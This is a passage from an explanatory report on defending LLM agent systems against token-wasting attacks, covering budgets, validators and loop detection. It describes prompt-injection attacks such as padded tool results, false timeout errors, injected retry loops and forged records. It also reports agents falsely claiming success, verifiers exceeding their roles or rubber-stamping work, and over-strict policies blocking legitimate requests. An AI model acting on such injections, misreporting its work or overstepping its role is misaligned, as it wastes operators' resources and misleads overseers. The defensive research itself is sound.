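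Ye and Tan's most striking result comes from a test on 70 programming problems. Agents with contracts used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 used by agents without them. The agents with contracts solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The token budget can't explain the saving. The published average and variance imply that every agent pair with a contract used fewer than 30,000 of its 50,000 tokens, so the budget never stopped a run. The agents with contracts were also limited to three rounds of revision instead of six, and they could see how much of their budget remained. Either difference could have reduced their token use.

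### Bounded Autonomy: a budget tested under attack

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) tested a shared budget against deliberate attempts to waste tokens. In their system, a single agent works through a graph of sub-tasks. The orchestrator loads this graph before work starts and doesn't allow changes to it. The agent can change its approach within a sub-task, but it can't create a new sub-task with its own budget.

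#### One budget per sub-task

A sub-task receives its budget once, after the orchestrator has verified that the work it depends on is complete. Retrying the sub-task, restarting the agent or renaming either doesn't add to its budget. Sub-tasks that can't start yet don't reserve any tokens.

The orchestrator sets the amount using records of earlier runs without attacks. These records must include the largest reservation a sub-task needed as well as the tokens it used. In the heat pump example, the worker uses 7,000 tokens in its first two calls, including its output, and then needs a reservation of 23,000 for the third, so it must start with 30,000 tokens although it will use only 15,000. Chen and colleagues calculate a high estimate of this starting amount from the earlier runs. The orchestrator takes the larger of this estimate and the reservation for the sub-task's first call, then adds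 2%.

Each model call then follows four steps:

1. **Reserve:** The orchestrator sets aside the maximum cost of the call.
2. **Dispatch:** It records that the call is starting and sends it to the model.
3. **Settle:** It records the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation.
4. **Release:** It checks the result and any side effects before passing the result to the agent.

#### The ledger

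At every moment, the orchestrator's accounts have to satisfy this equation:

cap = spent + reserved + sub-task budgets + unassigned + recovery fund

The table tracks a 300,000-token cap through the heat pump worker's first large call. In this simplified example, the sub-task receives 40,000 tokens, and its first call reserves 23,000 but uses 8,000.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Sub-task budgets | Unassigned | Recovery fund |
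|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 270,000 | 30,000 |
| The sub-task receives its budget | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 230,000 | 30,000 |
| The orchestrator reserves the call | 0 | 23,000 | 17,000 | 230,000 | 30,000 |
| The orchestrator settles the call | 8,000 | 0 | 32,000 | 230,000 | 30,000 |

Each row adds up to 300,000. Every event only moves tokens between columns, so spending can't exceed the cap as long as no call uses more tokens than were reserved for it.

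#### A recovery fund that retries can't refill

The recovery fund contains 10% of the cap. The orchestrator can use it when a sub-task exhausts its budget, gets stuck in a loop or fails because of a temporary fault. The agent then tries again with a fresh context rebuilt from verified information. Each request allows at most three such retries in total, all drawn from the same fund. If each failure added to the budget, an attacker could raise the budget by causing failures.

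#### What the design has to trust

The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot change the orchestrator or its records and the agent cannot call a model without going through the orchestrator. The provider must also report token use correctly and enforce the output limit.

The orchestrator also needs a reliable way to check that a sub-task is complete. A customer-service system can check a database to see whether an order has been cancelled, but no database records whether the Polish subsidy section is good enough. This makes the design harder to use for research reports, although the cap would still hold.

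### Results with and without attacks

Chen and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had the same task graph but no budgets or other defences. Both used the model Qwen3.8-Flash and were tested on 127 test tasks from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks in fields such as air travel, retail and telecoms.

Without an attack, the defence had little effect on these tasks on average. The defended agent used 0.2% more tokens than the undefended one, and both completed 76% of the tasks. Token use changed more within individual fields, rising by 9.1% in telecoms and falling by 20.0% in banking. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, total token use fell by 1.4% and success rose from 83% to 86%.

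The next table shows Qwen's results at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Reduction | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Four 128 KiB messages that stay in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | From 57% to 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | From 43% to 48% |

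The reductions differ mainly because the attacks affected the undefended agent so differently, multiplying its normal token use by 5.1, 1.5 and 1.2. With the defence, all three multipliers were between 1.15 and 1.18. The loop attack's reduction was only 5.1% because its four false errors left little excess to remove, so it doesn't show that the defence is weak against loops. A loop of 100 retries, like the one Fu and colleagues tested, would be a better test of the cap.

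The experiment also doesn't show how much of the saving came from the budgets. The system limits the size of tool results and, between sub-tasks, replaces old conversation with a short summary of facts. Both reduce token use on their own. Chen and colleagues didn't test the system without its budgets, though they did test it without its recovery fund.

The recovery fund had a large effect on success. These figures are averages over all intensities of each attack:

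| Attack | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Share of recovery fund used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded tool result | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Messages that stay in the context | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| False timeout errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without recovery, the defence would have been worse for users than the attack. The undefended agent still completed 57% of tasks under the persistent-context attack at its highest intensity, while the defended agent without recovery averaged 21% across all intensities.

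### When the budget runs out

A shared budget stops an attack from running up a very large bill, but it does so by refusing requests. Zhang and colleagues, who studied padded tool results, note that an attacker can exhaust a session budget and interrupt the task, but that costs keep growing without one. Either outcome may satisfy an attacker who only wants to hurt the operator.

Operators can reduce refusals by setting a higher budget, but this also lets an attack use more compute. For the heat pump report, under the earlier branching model with a 20% rejection rate, an honest request needs 12.5 sub-tasks on average. A budget of 25 sub-tasks would cut off about 10% of honest requests. A budget of 50 would cut off only about 1%, but an attack could then use up to four times as many sub-tasks as an average honest request.

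Real tasks may be harder to budget for, since Bai and colleagues found that token use sometimes differed 30-fold between runs of the same task. Zhang and colleagues also warn that fixed limits can interrupt long, legitimate work. In a small live test, their own set of limits, which includes a spending cap, blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 honest tasks finish. But those tasks had only four steps each, so the test is weak evidence about the long jobs that a cap is most likely to interrupt.

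How agents share a budget affects how much of a request they complete. When Khan let four agents draw on one five-cent fund, they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, with the split depending on which asked first. In the heat pump system, an attack on the worker covering Poland could use up a shared fund and leave the other four countries unfinished. With separate budgets, only the Polish part would fail, and the orchestrator could still deliver the rest of the report. But a worker with a difficult, honest sub-task couldn't use money the others had left over.

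Ye and Tan's pool of returned budgets is a compromise, because an agent can draw only on what other agents have returned. A shared recovery fund like Chen and colleagues' has a weakness similar to that of a common budget, since one sub-task under repeated attack could use all three attempts. A daily fund for all requests has the same problem on a larger scale. Unless each request also has its own limit, the 200 requests that lead to the injected page could exhaust the fund, and the operator would have to refuse unrelated users for the rest of the day.

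### Why a fixed graph suits some work better than others

Cancelling a flight involves much the same steps every time, so developers can list them in advance and measure what each one costs. Chen and colleagues used 354 training tasks to set the budgets and another 88 to choose the settings. They made separate estimates for each model and field, so an operator who switched models would need new measurements.

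Open research is less predictable. A worker might discover that Poland replaced its heat pump subsidy halfway through the year, which calls for an unplanned comparison. In a fixed graph, the agent has to fit that work into an existing sub-task and its budget, or leave it out. The restriction blocks the unnecessary sub-tasks that an attacker wants, but also the useful ones that re-planning is meant to add.

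However, the spending cap also works without a fixed graph, because Wang's inequality holds for any tree. A planner could still create new sub-tasks if their budgets came from the rejected sub-task's remaining balance or from a limited reserve. A fixed graph mainly makes it easier to choose sensible budgets and check that work is complete. For open research, an operator could keep the flexible plan and the overall cap, and accept that some honest requests will run out of budget before they finish.

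## Can a validator be made harder to manipulate?

Operators can make a validator harder to fool and limit what a wrong verdict costs them. The most reliable defences don't depend on a model's judgement. An ordinary program checks whatever it can, and the orchestrator lets a rejection lead only to a retry. Warnings to the model work less consistently, and a warning that makes a validator stricter can increase compute costs.

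### Replace the verdict with a test

A program that counts sources won't follow instructions in an injected paragraph. If the planner writes the checks before any worker opens a page, as in VeriMAP, the page can't change them. For the Polish part of the heat pump report, a program can check the length, the number of sources, and whether the sales figures match the statistics office's table.

Tests can still reject good work, especially if a model writes them. For *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote checking programs for 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

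Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In one set of runs with GPT-6-astra, the best-scoring model, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs did this, depending on the settings. Such a program has the same effect as a successful attack, because no draft can pass. If a third of sub-tasks had a check like this, and each rejection led to three new sub-tasks with newly written checks, this fault alone would bring the reproduction number to about 1, the threshold for runaway growth. Checks for small sub-tasks are probably easier to write than the ones tested here, which covered whole tasks.

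In one banking task, the model's program checked solutions against a list of permitted tools, but the model had left out a tool that looks up a customer's past disputes. The task allowed that tool, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had never confirmed that its program would accept a complete solution. *VerifierBench* recommends trying each program on one correct solution and on other solutions the task permits, but doesn't measure how much this helps. An orchestrator could apply the same idea by using a check only after that check has accepted a sample draft.

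Established tests have faults too. The researchers dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of errors in the existing tests or answer keys. In 35 of the dropped tasks, the software counted skipped tests as passes.

#### Tasks without a fixed test

Some requirements, such as a clear explanation of the subsidy, still need a model's judgement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how well a model judges work when it can't see the evidence of success. An agent repeatedly edited a web app's sign-up pages, and a simulator the agent couldn't access calculated how many users would sign up. A stronger model judged each change. It read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the simulator's results.

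The judge rejected three of the eight changes that raised sign-ups and accepted four of the ten that didn't. On a second task, where the pages had to meet five stated requirements, the same judge made no such errors, so its mistakes on the first task probably came from missing information. The pilot was small, with three runs of six rounds in each condition.

An operator can use this result by making requirements more concrete. "Explain the subsidy" could become "state the amount, who qualifies and when applications close". The validator can check those three points in the draft and the cited source, although a draft could pass all three checks and still be badly written.

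### Limit what a rejection can cause

When a model has to judge, software can restrict what it passes on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) lets a model that reads untrusted text return only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list written in advance. In the paper's shopping agent, one model reads each customer review and returns two scores from 0 to 10. A second model sees only the scores and decides what to buy. An instruction hidden in a review can't fit into a score, and no injection succeeded in any of the paper's three test systems.

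A validator could work the same way. It would return "accept" or "reject", and a rejection would include the number of a requirement in the original plan. It couldn't add a requirement for a comparison with Slovakia, because the plan doesn't contain one. The orchestrator could add facts it had calculated itself, such as "two sources found, three required". With this format, the validator could no longer pass a sentence from a web page to the next worker as an objection.

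The worker also loses the validator's explanation. Park and Choi found little harm from a similar restriction when they used the simulator's results to accept or reject changes. The final pages averaged 110 sign-ups when the agent learned only the verdict, compared with 113 when it also saw the numbers. This is weak evidence because each condition had only three runs. A worker with a subtle error to fix would probably need the explanation more.

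A validator with restricted output can still give a wrong verdict. Jacob and colleagues don't try to stop attacks that rely on false information, so a misleading review can still earn a high score. Injected text can likewise make a validator choose "reject".

#### The effect on the reproduction number

If a rejection can lead only to a retry, the reproduction number can't exceed 1, even if an attacker makes the validator reject every draft. With three attempts per sub-task, the heat pump request then takes at most 62 calls, instead of the 7,887 that five rounds of re-planning could cause.

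The orchestrator has to limit task splitting directly. Removing the validator's ability to create sub-tasks isn't enough if the planner still creates them after every rejection. Adding "sub-task too large" to the list of rejection reasons and letting it trigger a split doesn't help either, because an attacker would try to make the validator give that reason.

For example, it could let the planner split each of the five original sub-tasks once, into three, for a total of 20 sub-tasks. Three attempts at each take 240 calls, and planning and the final answer bring the maximum to 247. This keeps some of the benefit of splitting, which completed far more tasks than retrying in the ADaPT experiments.

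Software has to enforce these restrictions, because models don't reliably stay within a role that only a prompt describes. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared teams whose roles existed only in their prompts with teams whose roles the operating system enforced, with no attacker in either group. Verifiers tried to edit the worker's code 256 times in the prompt-only teams and 72 times in the enforced teams, where they had no permission to change it.

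### Show the validator the source, not the history

A validator needs the draft, the requirements and the passages that the draft cites, but not the worker's searches or the pages it opened but didn't use. In the heat pump example, the worker reads 7,000 tokens in its last call, then writes a 1,000-token draft. The draft and three cited 200-token passages would total 1,600 tokens, which would cost less to read and leave less room for injected text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly recommends removing text that later steps don't need, and having a model without tools read untrusted material.

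A validator should get its passages directly from the source, not from another agent's summary. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) placed forged records among genuine ones and asked agents about fictional facts. In one test with Claude Code, the main agent, Claude Opus 5, gave the forged answer in 1 of 180 cases when it read the records itself, and in 75 cases when the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back.

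The forgery lacked a reference that every genuine record had. Opus 5's output noted this every time it opened the file, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. An operator who uses a cheap validator may therefore lose the evidence that would expose a manipulation.

Wang and Mannby also tested verifiers as a defence. In a simulation with three models, a verifier that quoted the source prevented every error. A verifier that only asserted the correct answer did about as well with two of the models but worse with GPT-4o mini.

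In an actual agent system, agents gave the forged answer in 15 of 40 cases without a verifier. This fell to 3 of 40 with a verifier that required a quotation from the original record, and to 1 of 40 with a verifier told only that the records might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance, so the case for requiring quotations over just giving a warning is weak.

The experiment didn't measure cost, only correctness, and its attacker was trying to cause a wrong answer rather than a rejection. The genuine record was also always available. If a draft's only source for the Polish subsidy is the attacker's page, an accurate quotation could carry the injected text to the validator.

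### Warn the model

Fu and colleagues tested two kinds of warning against ten attacks, including the retry loop. A general warning said that test failures and tool outputs might contain misleading or unsafe instructions. A specific policy listed banned actions, such as reading secret keys, changing permissions and repeating a step a prescribed number of times. For each attack, the researchers also gave the agents a similar legitimate request.

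| Defence and outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| General warning: attacks that succeeded | 94.7% | 66.0% |
| General warning: legitimate requests completed | 100% | 88.7% |
| Specific policy: attacks that succeeded | 6.0% | 11.3% |
| Specific policy: legitimate requests completed | 60.7% | 20.7% |

The general warning had little effect on most attacks. The specific policy stopped most of them but also blocked a lot of legitimate work. For example, neither model completed any legitimate request involving an API key, a password that lets one program use another.

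The retry loop was easier to separate from normal work because a policy could ban the prescribed repetition without banning the step itself. Under the general warning, the loop still succeeded in 12 of 15 runs with Claude and in none with GPT-5.4-mini. The specific policy stopped it every time with both models, and both completed every legitimate counterpart. However, the legitimate counterpart was a single rebuild of the data store, so the results don't show whether agents would still repeat a step for a good reason, such as a test that fails at random.

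Such a rule is harder to write for a validator, because asking for more work is part of its job. The closest equivalent would forbid any demand outside the plan's requirements, which a fixed list of reasons already enforces without relying on the model. The effect of a prompt also varies between models. In the Telephone Loop experiment, stricter prompts clearly protected only one of the three vulnerable models.

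Suspicion worked well in Wang and Mannby's test, but a suspicious validator may also reject more good drafts, which would help an attacker who wants to run up the bill.

### The cost of a lenient or a strict validator

A validator that accepts work too readily saves money but lets bad work through. In Kim and colleagues' tests, verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work that failed the benchmark's own checks and rejected only 6.6% of the work that passed. Some verifiers approved faulty work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim that it was finished. These figures cover 1,083 runs; another 942 produced no valid verdict, often because of errors or timeouts. Treating a missing verdict as a rejection protects quality but adds the cost of more retries.

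Real verifiers differ widely in strictness. The retail verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* rejected 17% of correct results and 61% of wrong ones. The next table applies measured error rates to a hypothetical system in which 30% of drafts are bad and each rejection creates three new sub-tasks. A missing verdict from GPT-6-astra's programs counts as an error.

| Validator | Bad work rejected | Good work rejected | All drafts rejected | Reproduction number | Bad share of accepted work |
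|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 30% |
| *TeamBench* verifiers | 51% | 7% | 20% | 0.6 | 18% |
| Retail verifier | 61% | 17% | 30% | 0.9 | 17% |
| Programs by GPT-6-astra | 95% | 33% | 51% | 1.5 | 3% |

The strictest validator would cause exponential growth even without an attack. If each rejection led only to a retry, each sub-task would take about two attempts with that validator, compared with 1.25 with the *TeamBench* verifiers. Limiting what a rejection can cause would therefore also make a strict validator more practical. However, the rates come from different kinds of task, and the calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of passing. A program that rejects everything would never accept a retry.

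A limit on attempts solves the cost problem but not the quality problem. With s as the chance of acceptance and M as the limit, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected number of attempts as

(1 − (1 − s)ᴹ)/s

With s = 0.49 and a limit of three attempts, a sub-task takes 1.8 on average. If an attacker makes the validator reject everything, each sub-task takes three. The policy in the paper keeps the last attempt even if the validator rejected it. This would happen for about 13% of sub-tasks without the attack and for all of them with it. The orchestrator could mark these results as unverified in the final report.

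A stricter validator doesn't always improve the result either. When Kim and colleagues removed the verifier from teams using Gemini 3 Flash, the average score on 155 tasks rose by 5.5 percentage points. In one case, a verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard in a software repair, and the worker broke a test while adding it.

### Detect a lack of progress

An orchestrator can also stop a loop that isn't making progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a lack of progress as several rounds without a measurable change, such as three identical outputs in a row. It recommends then handing the task to a person or a higher-level orchestrator.

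A detector that compares outputs word for word would miss some attacks. In Fu and colleagues' retry loop, the injected text told the agent to number its attempts, so its messages changed each time while the test result stayed the same. In the LoopTrap example about capital cities, the agent kept trying new websites. A detector should therefore compare a measure of progress, such as the test result or the number of unmet requirements.

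If the orchestrator stops a sub-task as soon as a retry fails to reduce the number of unmet requirements, a sub-task with six requirements can have at most seven attempts, whatever the validator reports. The rule would also stop an uncompromised worker that fixed one problem but caused another, and no experiment has yet measured how often that would happen.

Stopping stagnant runs would probably save little on ordinary tasks. *DynSTEER* (2026) estimates that it would have saved 4.9% of steps on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, and 4.5% on ToolSandbox, which tests tool use.

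In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead asked the agent after each step whether it could still finish within its budget. Stopping each run the first time the agent answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant had the largest saving but also the highest rate of false alarms, answering "impossible" in 6.6% of the checks in runs that went on to succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest saving and the lowest false alarm rate, 2.2%.

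The warnings usually came late. In runs that failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. Termination poisoning might make these forecasts even less reliable.

Early signs of failure are a poor reason to restart a run. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors could partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but did no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold, letting the run continue solved more tasks than restarting and used fewer tokens on average.

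Restarts help more if they keep useful work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite another system in which restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while carrying over the code edits raised it to 71.8%. That result used a monitor set to allow false alarms in 25% of cases.

An orchestrator can also check whether a task is possible before starting it. *CURA* (2026) describes such a check for agents that operate a computer. The check refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones, at an average cost of $0.007 per refusal. The seven it missed cost 2.8 times as much as an average task, and all seven ended with the agent falsely claiming success. Across all tasks, 64 of the agent's 71 failures ended with such a claim, so a progress detector can't replace a validator that checks the result.
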